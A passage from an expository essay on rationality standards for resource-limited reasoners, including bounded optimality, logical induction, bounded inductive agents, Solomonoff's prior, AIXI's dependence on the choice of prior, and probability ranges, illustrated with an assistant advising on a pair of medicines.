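Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of all programs M can run, and l is any one of them. **E** is a set of environments the system might face, each with a probability. V is the value of running l on M in those environments, and "argmax" means the program with the highest V.

Running l on M produces a behaviour, written Agent(l, M), which covers what the system does at each moment after any series of observations. This includes doing nothing while it is still computing, so slowness counts against a program. In a particular environment E, the behaviour produces a history of events, and a utility function U gives that history a value. V(l, M, **E**) is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each environment. Someone has to supply those probabilities, and the best program may depend on them.

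Some program always meets this standard. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of those programs has the highest expected score in tournament chess.

The program needn't contain the designer's utility function or any credences. Russell and Subramanian judge a system by what it does, whether or not it reasons, so a program that breaks the laws of probability could be the best one for its machine. Lindley's claim that uncertainties must combine as probabilities do would be false of that program, although a designer could still use probabilities to show that it was the best.

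### Three rules and an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with a machine that has three decision rules. Rule 1 takes 2 seconds and recommends an act with an expected value of 0.2. Rule 2 takes 5 seconds and recommends an act worth 0.5, and rule 3 takes 7 seconds and recommends an act worth 0.7. A program is a list of rules to run in order. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. When it does, the machine follows the best rule it has finished, or earns nothing if it has finished none.

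If the machine runs all three rules, rule 1 finishes after 2 seconds, rule 2 after 7, and rule 3 after 14, which is always too late. The deadline has a 0.5 chance of falling between 2 and 7 seconds and a 0.3 chance of falling between 7 and 10, so the program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation gives the value of the other programs.

| Program | Rules finish after (seconds) | Expected value |
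|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Rule 2 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Rule 3 | 7 | 0.21 |
| Rule 1, then 2 | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| Rule 1, then 3 | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| Rule 2, then 3 | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| All three in order | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

Running the rules in a different order never helps, so 0.25 is the most this machine can achieve, and four programs achieve it. Rule 3 gives the best recommendations but is too slow to be the best program by itself. If the deadline were certain to come after 8 seconds, rule 3 alone would be best, with a value of 0.7.

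They also simulated a machine that reads postal codes and has to send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives, with a reject bin available if it has no reading yet. They assumed that a recognition program running for t seconds reads the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), or about 59% after one second and 93% after three. They compared single programs with sequences of programs that started with a quick one. When letters arrived every ten seconds on average, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single program on the same hardware. Sequences also held up better when arrival times were more variable, because the quick program had already produced an answer if the next letter came early. The 7% depends on the assumed accuracy curve, but the comparison shows that a better program can improve results even when nobody can improve the machine.

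### Allowing for a faster machine

Russell and Subramanian could calculate the best program when programs were short lists of rules. Nobody can do this for most software, so they also defined a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, on a machine k times as fast, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. The value of k has to be the same whichever program it is compared with. The comparison uses the worst environment at each level of complexity and ignores environments below some minimum complexity. Computer scientists allow similar slack when they call a sorting method optimal even though another method takes half as many steps.

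The slack allows a single program to work for every deadline. In the three-rule example, the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds are no rule, rule 1, rule 1 and rule 3. The combined program runs these in order. On a machine four times as fast, it finishes rule 1 after 0.5 seconds and rule 3 after 2.75. Running rule 1 and then rule 2 on the original machine produces results after 2 and 7 seconds, so the combined program is never behind, whenever the deadline comes.

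If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds, the combined program on the faster machine is worth about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. Most of this gain comes from the hardware, since rule 3 alone would be worth about 0.58 on the faster machine. The combined program is worth slightly less, but it works without any knowledge of the deadline.

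Russell and Subramanian said they would be happy with such a program unless k were enormous. A user might be less happy, even with a k of 4. An assistant with ten seconds per question would then need 40 seconds' worth of computing to match the best ten-second program, and the property doesn't guarantee anything about how well it does in ten.

### Deciding how long to think

Metalevel rationality may seem the most natural way to account for the resources that thinking uses. The statistician I. J. Good called it "type II rationality" in 1971 and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted by Russell and Subramanian).

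In the medicines example, the assistant starts with a credence of 0.9 in safety. With the values given earlier, taking both medicines is worth −1 and calling the pharmacist is worth 5, so the user should call. A warning in the database would only strengthen the case for calling. If the assistant finds none, its credence rises to 0.95 and taking both is worth 4.5, still less than 5. The lookup can't change the choice, so it isn't worth doing if it has even a small downside. For a user who valued a harmful interaction at −50 instead of −100, finding no warning would make taking both worth 7. The lookup would then raise the expected value from 5 to 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6, so it would be worth doing if its downside were less than 1.6.

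But the assistant had to work through every possible result to find this out, which may well have taken longer than the lookup. Perhaps it should first have considered whether that calculation was worth doing, but this would have taken thought too, and the same question would arise about that thought, and so on without end. In chess, where the computations are examinations of possible positions, choosing the best positions to examine can be harder than choosing a move.

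Russell and Subramanian reply that we should optimize the program instead of the single decision. A program makes many decisions, and its designer can compare it with other programs before running it. The assistant's developer could do the calculation above once and store the result as a rule, such as recommending the pharmacist without a lookup whenever the possible harm is severe. The assistant would then follow the rule without considering whether to think. Russell and Subramanian allow that Good may also have been thinking about program design, although he seemed to them to be discussing how much to deliberate about each decision.

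Schwarz makes a related point in defence of expected utility. The rule to maximize it concerns which act a person chooses, and they don't have to choose it by calculating. If calculating takes time or effort, doing the better act straight away generally has a higher expected utility than calculating first. Someone who brushes their teeth out of habit may therefore be maximizing expected utility with very little effort. This is a good answer to critics who think the rule requires endless arithmetic, but it doesn't help people who can't tell which act is better. Schwarz's ideal agents don't need to calculate because they are already certain of everything their evidence implies.

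*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes Russell's approach as moving the decision problem up a level, from the agent to its design. The designer also has limited time, and deciding how long to search for a better program leads to the same regress. This is a serious practical difficulty, but it doesn't make the standard circular. Whether a program is the best one for its machine doesn't depend on how anyone found it, so even a program found by luck could meet the standard.

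### Available to whom?

In Schwarz's example, you could win the £100 by saying "181 and 457", and nothing prevents you from saying that. But in another sense the option isn't open to you, because you don't know that those are the words to say.

The same ambiguity affects programs. Suppose a machine will only ever face the question about 82,717. Its best program prints "181 and 457" at once, even if nobody has ever factored the number. Russell and Subramanian's definition assigns probabilities to environments but not to mathematical facts, which are the same in every environment. So their best program is the one a designer who knew all of mathematics would choose. In this respect, the standard resembles the objective "ought", under which the rescuers should have blocked whichever shaft the miners were in.

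We could instead count only the methods that a designer could find with a given budget and the knowledge of the time. This fits how people criticize developers. If a company could easily have connected its assistant to a drug database and didn't, the assistant's poor answers reflect badly on the company, whether or not a better, undiscovered program exists.

A still narrower reading counts only what the system itself can do now. If we hold the whole program fixed, the system can do only what that program makes it do, so every system uses the best method available to it and meets the standard trivially. The reading is useful only if we leave some of the system's behavior open, such as whether the assistant checks the database or answers from memory. An assistant that answers from memory when it could have checked may then fall short, even if its developer did everything possible.

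These readings also differ in how easy they are to test. A tester would have to rule out every alternative to prove that a system runs the best program its machine can hold. Disproving it takes only one better program, such as the sequences that outperformed the single programs in the mail-sorting simulation.

None of these readings determines what a system should believe about the factors of 82,717 before it has computed them. Researchers have proposed two criteria for reasoners in that position, and a computer program can meet both.

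### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues developed the first by weakening the betting argument for coherence. In their setting, every mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. The reasoner's credence in a claim on a given day is the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell that share. A separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders place orders based on the prices so far. Each trader must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

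A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. "Possible" covers every outcome for the claims that the theorems proved so far haven't ruled out. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 by then and makes a certain profit of 50 cents a day from then on. Traders can also profit from claims that nobody ever settles. If a theorem shows that at least one of two claims is true, a trader can buy ten shares in the first at 20 cents and ten in the second at 30 cents, spending $5 on shares worth at least $10.

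The traders' orders must also change smoothly with the prices. Otherwise traders could profit at any price from a claim such as "the price of this claim is below 50 cents", by buying it at 49 cents, when it is true, and selling it at 50, when it is false. If its orders change smoothly, a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 50 will neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one and searches for prices at which the combined trader makes almost no profit.

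This one requirement implies that the credence in each claim settles on a final value, and that the final values are coherent, with 1 for every theorem. The reasoner also learns patterns long before it could prove each case. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take vastly longer to run for each larger input, with no general proof that its outputs are limited to those three numbers. After some finite time, the reasoner will be nearly certain by day n that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program on that input would take until long after day n. If nobody can efficiently predict remote digits of π, the reasoner will also come to assign a credence of about 0.1 to the claim that such a digit is a 7.

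The criterion also implies a weak form of calibration. If the frequency of truth among claims given a credence of 0.5 settles down, it must settle at 0.5, but it may never settle. Suppose one claim depends on a digit of π that the reasoner can't compute, the next ten all depend on a second such digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on, with the claims in each group all true or all false together. A credence of 0.5 in each claim is sensible. But after a group of a billion claims, nearly all the claims given 0.5 will have turned out the same way, and the frequency will swing back and forth forever as the groups grow. A tester who looked only at the record would wrongly conclude that the reasoner was badly calibrated.

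None of this has to happen by a particular date. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a reasoner that meets the criterion will still meet it if we change its credences on any finite number of days. In their example, every credence is set to 0 on day 23. Traders can make only a limited profit from such mistakes, and exploitation requires unlimited profit. A system could therefore assign nonsense to every claim for its first thousand years and still meet the criterion, and no finite record of answers could prove that a system fails it.

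Nobody can calculate in general how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could compute, for every provable claim and every threshold below 1, a day after which the reasoner's credence would stay above the threshold. We could then find out whether any given claim was provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a threshold that the credence failed to exceed at some point after the computed day. Credences in unprovable claims always settle below 1, so one of the searches would succeed. But no program can determine for every claim whether it is provable, so no program can compute those days.

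Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical because it uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to work on. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will require for a given task, which is what a system with ten seconds to answer most needs to know.

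### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a criterion for choices. In their example, an agent can either receive the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, or take 0.6 for certain. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should compute the digit and choose accordingly, which is probably impossible in practice. If nobody can predict the digit better than a coin toss, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

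Their agent faces an endless series of choices. In each round, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what the other options would have paid. Its rivals are a set of methods called hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

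- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations in some rounds. The total by which the rewards in those rounds fell short of the promises must grow without limit.

The agent may therefore ignore a rival that keeps making better offers only if it has tried the rival's advice and found it disappointing.

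To see how the conditions combine, suppose each round offers a choice between a new remote digit of π and a certain amount x, which varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the certain amount and promises exactly x. That promise is always kept, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, following this advice earns 0.5 on average, so the estimates must also eventually be at least 0.49. Other hypotheses promise amounts closer to 0.5, which pushes the estimates up to the larger of x and 0.5. By the first condition, the agent must earn this much on average. To do so, it must take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the certain amount when x is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

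More generally, if every round has an option that guarantees some reward, and an efficient method can identify that option, a BRIA's average reward will eventually be at least as high as the average guaranteed reward. It therefore avoids Dutch books in the long run. In Newcomb's problem, it learns to take only box B, because it compares methods by the rewards they bring when it follows them. Oesterheld and colleagues don't require low regret, partly because minimizing regret can mean minimizing the rewards an agent obtains. The player who always took both boxes, for example, had no regret but ended up far poorer.

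One way to build a BRIA is to hold an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money, but every hypothesis receives a small allowance that lets it bid again later.

The auction takes slightly more computing time than the hypotheses do. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable, since, apart from some trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a given time limit can't itself run within that limit. The criterion therefore compares a BRIA only with methods that take less computing time than it does. An agent could meet the criterion and still do worse than another program that takes just as long, so being a BRIA doesn't prove that an agent uses the best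 method the machine can run.

Like those of logical induction, the guarantees also hold only in the limit. A BRIA has to learn to treat remote binary digits of π as even bets, but it needn't do so at first. It could choose badly in each of its first million rounds and still qualify, because a finite run of losses doesn't change an average over an endless series. A single test adds at most 1 to a hypothesis's total shortfall, so the agent has to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects to get. If a hypothesis kept promising excellent results from untried pairs of medicines, an assistant that met the criterion would have to keep trying such pairs forever, though it could do so more and more rarely.

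Oesterheld and colleagues accept this drawback in exchange for a criterion that people can build agents to meet, since boundedly optimal programs are usually hard to design. They also hold that no theory could specify how to make the best use of ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. Bounded optimality applies to an assistant that has ten seconds to answer a question about two medicines, but to use it, a developer would need to know how likely various questions and answers are, and then find the best program for them.

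## Whether evidence fixes one correct probability

Two equally careful developers may disagree about how likely various questions and answers are, and so can two reasoners that obey the laws of probability. In the medicines example, the assistant began with a credence of 0.9 that the pair was safe, found a warning in the database, and ended at 0.7. Suppose a second assistant begins at 0.99 and agrees with the first about how often safe and unsafe pairs carry warnings. After the same warning, its credence is 0.96. Both assistants are coherent and conditionalized correctly, but a user who needs a credence of about 0.95 before taking both medicines should call the pharmacist if the first assistant is right and take them if the second is.

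Philosophers disagree about whether one of the two assistants must have made a mistake. Richard Feldman and Roger White have defended uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in any claim. Permissivists, including Thomas Kelly and Miriam Schoenfield, think the same evidence can allow several credences, so both assistants may be reasonable. A third group thinks the evidence supports only a range, perhaps from 0.7 to 0.96, and that a more exact figure would be made up.

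White objected in 2005 that if several credences were permissible, a person might as well take a pill that installed one of them at random. Schoenfield answers that people weigh evidence by different standards, and each person expects their own standards to lead closer to the truth. Under the Brier score, for example, the assistant with a credence of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 from stating 0.7 and 0.28 from stating 0.96, so it expects the pill to increase its penalty. This is a good reason for each assistant to keep its credence, but it doesn't help the user decide which assistant to believe.

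Uniqueness would help the user only if somebody could say which credence is right. It could be true even if nobody ever found the rule for working that out, but then no developer could build a system to follow the rule.

### When the prior stops mattering

People with different priors often disagree less as evidence comes in. Suppose two people are predicting the next toss of a bent coin. Each has a beta prior, a standard way of spreading credence over the possible chances of heads. With the prior Beta(a, b), the credence that the next toss will land heads is a/(a + b). Each head adds 1 to a, and each tail adds 1 to b. Someone with Beta(20, 2) therefore reasons as if they had already counted 20 heads and 2 tails.

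| Evidence | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(20, 2) | Beta(20,000, 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 7 heads in 10 tosses | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 tosses | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.900 |

After ten tosses, the first two people still differ by 0.17. After a thousand, they differ by 0.005, which would affect hardly any decision. The third person starts with the same credence in heads as the second but holds it a thousand times more firmly, and needs a million tosses to get down to 0.705. For any amount of evidence, there is a coherent prior strong enough that the evidence would barely change it.

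Convergence also requires a prior that doesn't rule out the truth. Someone who is certain that the coin is fair will keep the probability of heads at 0.5 no matter how many heads come up. And people have to agree on what earlier tosses show about later ones. If one of them thinks the coin's owner swaps it after every thousand tosses, their probabilities will differ again at toss 1,001.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use a version for reasoners that spread their credence over a list of hypotheses. If the list includes the process that produces the data, with a prior above zero, the reasoner's predictions converge on the true probabilities with probability 1. The process needn't be stable and may include other learning agents.

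A low prior for the truth slows this down by a limited amount. If the true hypothesis has prior w, the reasoner gives any series of observations at least w times its probability under the true hypothesis. The reasoner's total logarithmic penalty is therefore at most ln(1/w) higher than that of someone who knew the truth from the start, however long the series. For a prior of one in a thousand, that is about 6.9.

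A one-off question may never meet these conditions. The user takes this pair of medicines once, at one age and in one state of health, and the outcome comes too late to inform the decision. The two assistants could agree by looking at many similar cases, but they would first have to agree which cases were similar.

### Which cases count as similar

Suppose 97% of 10,000 patients who took both medicines came to no harm. Among the 400 who were over seventy, the figure was 92%, and among the 25 of those who also took a blood thinner, it was 80%. A user who belongs to all three groups could estimate their chance of avoiding harm as 97%, 92% or 80% from the same records. John Venn described this difficulty, now known as the reference class problem, in the nineteenth century.

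Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But nobody can say exactly when statistics become reliable, and two classes may overlap without either containing the other. For example, 99% of people who have taken one of the medicines for years may come to no harm, but the user may have taken it for years and also be over seventy. Neither class contains the other, and there may be no records of people in both.

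A Bayesian can combine the groups instead of choosing one. The assistant could start from the 92% for everyone over seventy and adjust it for the 25 patients on blood thinners. It gets 83% if it gives the 92% the same weight as data from ten patients, and 90% if it gives it the weight of a hundred. The right weight depends on how much blood thinners usually change the effects of other medicines, and the assistant needs a prior for that too. Hájek has argued that the problem of choosing a group affects every major account of probability, including those that treat probabilities as credences.

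### Treating every possibility alike

The principle of indifference, an old proposal for fixing the prior, gives equal credence to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. But people can divide up the possibilities in different ways, which can lead to different credences. Indifference between all the chances a coin might have of landing heads gives the prior Beta(1, 1), and so a credence of 0.67 in heads on the next toss after 7 heads in 10 tosses. Indifference between all the sequences of heads and tails gives a credence of 0.5, even after a million heads in a row, because for every sequence that continues with heads there is one that continues with tails.

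The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, some with William Macready, generalize the second kind of indifference. According to one of them, if we give equal weight to every possible way new cases could turn out, all methods of learning from examples have the same average error in predicting those cases. After seven wet days, a program that predicts more rain does no better on this average than one that predicts a dry day because the last seven were wet.

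The theorems rule out a proof that one method of learning predicts better than its rivals whatever the world is like. They don't show that all methods are equally good, though people sometimes conclude this. The equal weights are themselves a prior, and an odd one, because under it the past gives no information about the future, and anyone who learns from experience has already rejected it.

This is compatible with Hedge's guarantee, which holds for any series of losses. Suppose Hedge follows ten advisers who independently guess the results of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. Hedge will be wrong about 500 times, and the luckiest adviser about 476 times. The difference, Hedge's regret, is about 24, which is within the limit of 34 even though neither Hedge nor the advisers can predict the tosses better than chance.

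### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a much better candidate for a single correct prior. It considers every pattern that a computer program could produce and gives more credence to simpler patterns, meaning those that shorter programs can produce.

The definition uses a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, including one written for another machine if it also has an interpreter. Suppose we feed this machine random bits from a fair coin. The chance that the coin produces a particular program of length n is 2^(−n), so a program of 10 bits gets about a million times as much weight as one of 30 bits. The prior probability that the data will begin with a string x is

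M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

To predict the next bit, a reasoner conditionalizes by dropping every program that disagrees with the data so far and comparing the weights of those that remain. No computer can do this exactly, but the definition covers every computable pattern and gives each one a starting weight above zero.

It also learns quickly. When a program produces the data without randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Hutter (2003) thought it fair to say, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, that sequence prediction now had a universally optimal solution. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still defend the prior in *From AGI to ASI* as motivated from first principles rather than arbitrary.

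The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A program that takes 10 bits on one machine might take 500 on another. Under the invariance theorem, switching between universal machines changes every program's length by at most a constant, because any universal machine can imitate any other with an interpreter of fixed length. The limit on wrong predictions therefore changes by a constant too, but the theorem doesn't limit how large the constant can be.

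The choice of machine can almost completely determine a single prediction. If a record of 100 days of weather has no pattern that would let a short program reproduce it, we can still design a universal machine on which the one-bit program "1" prints those 100 days followed by endless rain, while a program that starts with "0" runs as it would on an ordinary machine. After the 100 days, a reasoner using this machine is almost certain of rain on day 101. If we instead design the machine so that "1" prints the same 100 days followed by endless dry weather, the reasoner is almost certain that day 101 will be dry.

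One wrong forecast would eliminate either special program, so neither reasoner would be misled for long, but a user who only needs to know about day 101 still gets two opposite answers. A critic could also object that we designed the machines after seeing the record, when a prior should come before the evidence. That is a fair complaint about our conduct, but it isn't a reason within Solomonoff's theory to exclude either machine.

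### AIXI and its dependence on the machine

AIXI is an ideal agent that combines Solomonoff's prior with expected utility. At each step, it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter described it as a theory without adjustable parameters and argued that it is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

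Shane Legg and Hutter later used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence. With rewards scaled so that their total lies between 0 and 1, an agent's score is

Υ(π) = the sum of w(ν) × V(π, ν) over all computable environments ν

Here π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing an action after any history), w(ν) is the prior weight of environment ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of following π in ν. AIXI gets the highest score by definition, provided the score and the agent use the same machine.

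Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed an indifference prior for an AIXI that cares only about its first m steps. Every program on the machine that defines this prior begins with m secret bits, and the machine uses each bit to decide whether to reverse the agent's next action before passing it to the environment. Because the bits are random, the environment receives random actions whatever the agent chooses. The expected reward is then the same for every policy, so AIXI has no reason to prefer any action to another. They call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and has to be rebuilt if the agent's lifetime gets longer.

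Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is more worrying. It can be built around any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. It favors an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI would ordinarily expect for as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure, an outcome they called "hell". In their proof, the prior can favor this environment over the ordinary mixture of environments by any ratio, however large. For example, the environment could get 99% of the prior and the ordinary mixture 1%.

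An agent that departs from the policy gets nothing with 99% probability and at most 1 otherwise, so departing is worth at most 0.01. If the agent expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing, it will do nothing. Its experience can't correct the prior, because the two possibilities predict the same observations until it departs. For instance, the policy might be to predict a series of bits in a way that gets every third one right. AIXI would keep earning a third of the available reward, although tossing a coin would earn half.

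This leads to their results about intelligence scores. Some computable policy scores close to the minimum, since a program can store the worst actions for a long opening stretch and later rewards count for little. An AIXI whose prior makes it dogmatic about that policy will score nearly as badly on the original measure. Conversely, for any computable policy, there is a universal prior under which that policy scores close to the maximum, because AIXI itself would follow the policy nearly all the time. "Do nothing" could be almost the most intelligent policy there is. (Leike and Hutter construct a separate prior for each result.)

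They also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in one. For any two different policies, some computable environment reproduces the history up to the point where they first act differently, then rewards one policy's action forever and punishes the other's. Pareto optimality resembles admissibility, which Wald used to narrow the choice of statistical methods, but it excludes no policy when applied to all computable environments.

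Prediction is safer than acting because a forecaster sees the weather regardless of its forecast, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions. AIXI learns the value of the policy it follows but may never learn that another policy would have been better.

### Can AIXI avoid bad priors?

Leike and Hutter's results concern machines designed to cause trouble, so one reply is to restrict the theory to natural machines. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify these by how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another suggestion is to allow only machines for which a short interpreter is enough to simulate them on some reference machine, or the reference machine on them, in either direction. Leike and Hutter point out that someone then has to choose the reference machine. The length requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because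 the dogmatic machine in the 1% example above needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary one.

*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) measures an agent's complexity using the agent's own environment as the reference machine. This spares an outside observer from choosing a machine arbitrarily. It wouldn't give the agent a prior, though, because the agent would have to know what its environment was like before it could start learning about it. As a practical remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest training a general predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. People would then have to choose data instead of a reference machine, but they would have at least some idea of what they were choosing.

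Another remedy is to make the agent explore. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, recommends Thompson sampling. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current credences, acts for a while as if it were in that environment, and then picks again. Under the dogmatic prior above, about one pick in a hundred would be an environment without the punishment, so the agent would eventually depart from the policy and find out whether the threat was real. Leike proved that the value of this method converges to that of the best policy, whereas AIXI's may not.

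If the threat is real, however, the agent's own choice leaves it with a reward of 0 forever. It still meets the criterion, because its actions can no longer change its reward and every policy is therefore equally good. Like a BRIA, an assistant that explored in this way would have to try untested pairs of medicines. Exploration removes dependence on the prior only where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

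*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) drops the assumption that an agent stands outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that uses Solomonoff's prior to predict its own actions along with its observations. They tested it on an environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it. A person would notice this quickly, but they proved that the agent may never learn it if an adversary chooses the actions. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. They also found that rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem for environments without randomness, and that an earlier design solves it by including the agent among its hypotheses.

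Meulemans and colleagues developed agents of this last kind, which can learn to predict one another correctly. But they found that dogmatic beliefs can become worse, because such an agent treats its own actions as evidence about the world. It may believe that departing from a policy would be a sign that it lives in a world with low rewards. They proved that for any policy without randomness, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best response.

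AIXI's optimality can't be a reason to accept its prior, since an equally "optimal" agent with another universal prior may do nothing forever. This doesn't mean that AIXI would behave badly with a sensible prior. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and Genewein and colleagues likewise describe it as optimal on average under its prior, not in every environment.

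### The case for ranges

If no rule picks out one prior, a reasoner could use several at once and report the range of answers. The philosopher Seamus Bradley gives one of the main arguments for this. Suppose one coin has landed heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses, and a second coin has never been tossed. A reasoner with exact credences may give 0.5 to heads for both coins, although it knows a great deal about the first and almost nothing about the second.

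Supporters of exact credences reply that the difference appears in how the reasoner learns. One more head barely changes its credence for the first coin but could raise its credence for the second from 0.5 to 0.67. This answers the objection that exact credences can't represent the amount of evidence, but it doesn't explain why the reasoner should start with exactly Beta(1, 1) for the second coin. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, with Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, has argued that it can be more rational to admit to lacking the information to choose a prior than to act as if one had it. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who writes on decisions with very long-term effects, worries that in such cases an arbitrary choice between exact credences may determine which act looks best.

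In 1996, Peter Walley proposed a model that gives a range of probabilities, whose width indicates how much evidence there is. For a coin, the reasoner uses every beta prior whose parameters a and b add up to 2. Before any tosses, the probability of heads could be anything between 0 and 1. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it lies between 0.58 and 0.75, and after 700 in 1,000, between 0.699 and 0.701.

Someone still had to choose the total of 2. With a total of 22, the range after ten tosses would run from 0.22 to 0.91. If the reasoner kept every beta prior, whatever its total, the range would always run from 0 to 1, because some priors would have totals so large that the tosses barely changed them. Using a range therefore makes the arbitrary choice less drastic but doesn't eliminate it.

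Solomonoff's prior can itself be read as a range. Some programs stop producing output, and no general method can identify them all in advance, so the probabilities of the possible next bits add up to less than 1. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) discuss interpreting the missing probability either as the chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent could mean death, or as total ignorance about what comes next. In one of their examples, 0 and 1 each have a probability of 0.25 as the first bit, which leaves half the probability missing. If the missing half represents ignorance, the probability of a 1 lies anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. They find the ignorance interpretation at least as natural as the other, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death.

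### Choosing with a range

Ranges can leave choices undetermined, which is the usual objection to them, but only when the difference between the priors affects the choice. With a range from 0.7 to 0.96, the user who needs a probability of at least 0.95 can't tell whether to take both medicines and has good reason to look for more evidence. The user who risks only drowsiness needs just 0.58, so taking both is better anywhere in the range.

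In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out the best-known rule for choosing when the evidence doesn't fix one probability. The rule prefers the option with the better worst case, so the cautious user would call the pharmacist.

Such rules can go wrong over a series of choices, as the philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010. Suppose the probability of rain lies between 0.3 and 0.7. One bet wins 15 if it rains and loses 10 if it doesn't, and another wins 15 if it doesn't rain and loses 10 if it does. In the worst case, each bet has an expected value of 0.3 × 15 − 0.7 × 10 = −2.5, so a reasoner who considers them one at a time refuses both. Yet accepting both would win 5 whether or not it rains. A reasoner with any exact credence would accept at least one, because the expected values of the two bets always add up to 5.

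A reasoner who knows that both bets are coming can evaluate them as a pair and accept both. This is a reasonable defence of probability ranges for someone who plans ahead. It is less useful to an assistant that answers each question separately, since it may never learn that two of its cautious answers together caused a user to miss a guaranteed gain.

### What a choice of prior does to each standard

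Under Lindley's version of the Bayesian standard, both 0.7 and 0.96 are correct, so a developer who wants to criticize one of the two assistants has to criticize its prior.

The standard of results can be used without a prior to determine which act was in fact best, but people need a prior to choose an act beforehand. The rescuers used one when they treated the two shafts as equally likely. Calculating regret doesn't require probabilities for the losses, but a designer still has to choose the advisers and their starting weights. If the weights are unequal, ln(1/w) replaces ln N in Hedge's limit on regret against an adviser that starts with a share w of the total weight. At the learning rate used earlier, Hedge's regret over 1,000 rounds is at most about 22 against an adviser that starts with half the weight, and about 68 against one that starts with a thousandth.

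Calibration depends least on the prior, because a tester can check it against a record. If 1,000 pairs of medicines like this one carried warnings and 700 turned out safe, the assistant that stated 0.7 did better, wherever its prior came from. The tester still has to decide which pairs are like this one, and a different reference class might favor the other assistant.

Bounded optimality includes a prior in its definition, because it averages a program's value over environments with given probabilities, much as Legg and Hutter's score does. In Russell and Subramanian's example with three decision rules, the best program depended on when the deadline was likely to come. The standard still excludes some programs. Whatever the probabilities, a program that ran rule 1 twice before rule 2 would never beat one that ran it once. Russell and Subramanian's weaker, asymptotic version of bounded optimality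 doesn't need probabilities, but it needs a measure of complexity.

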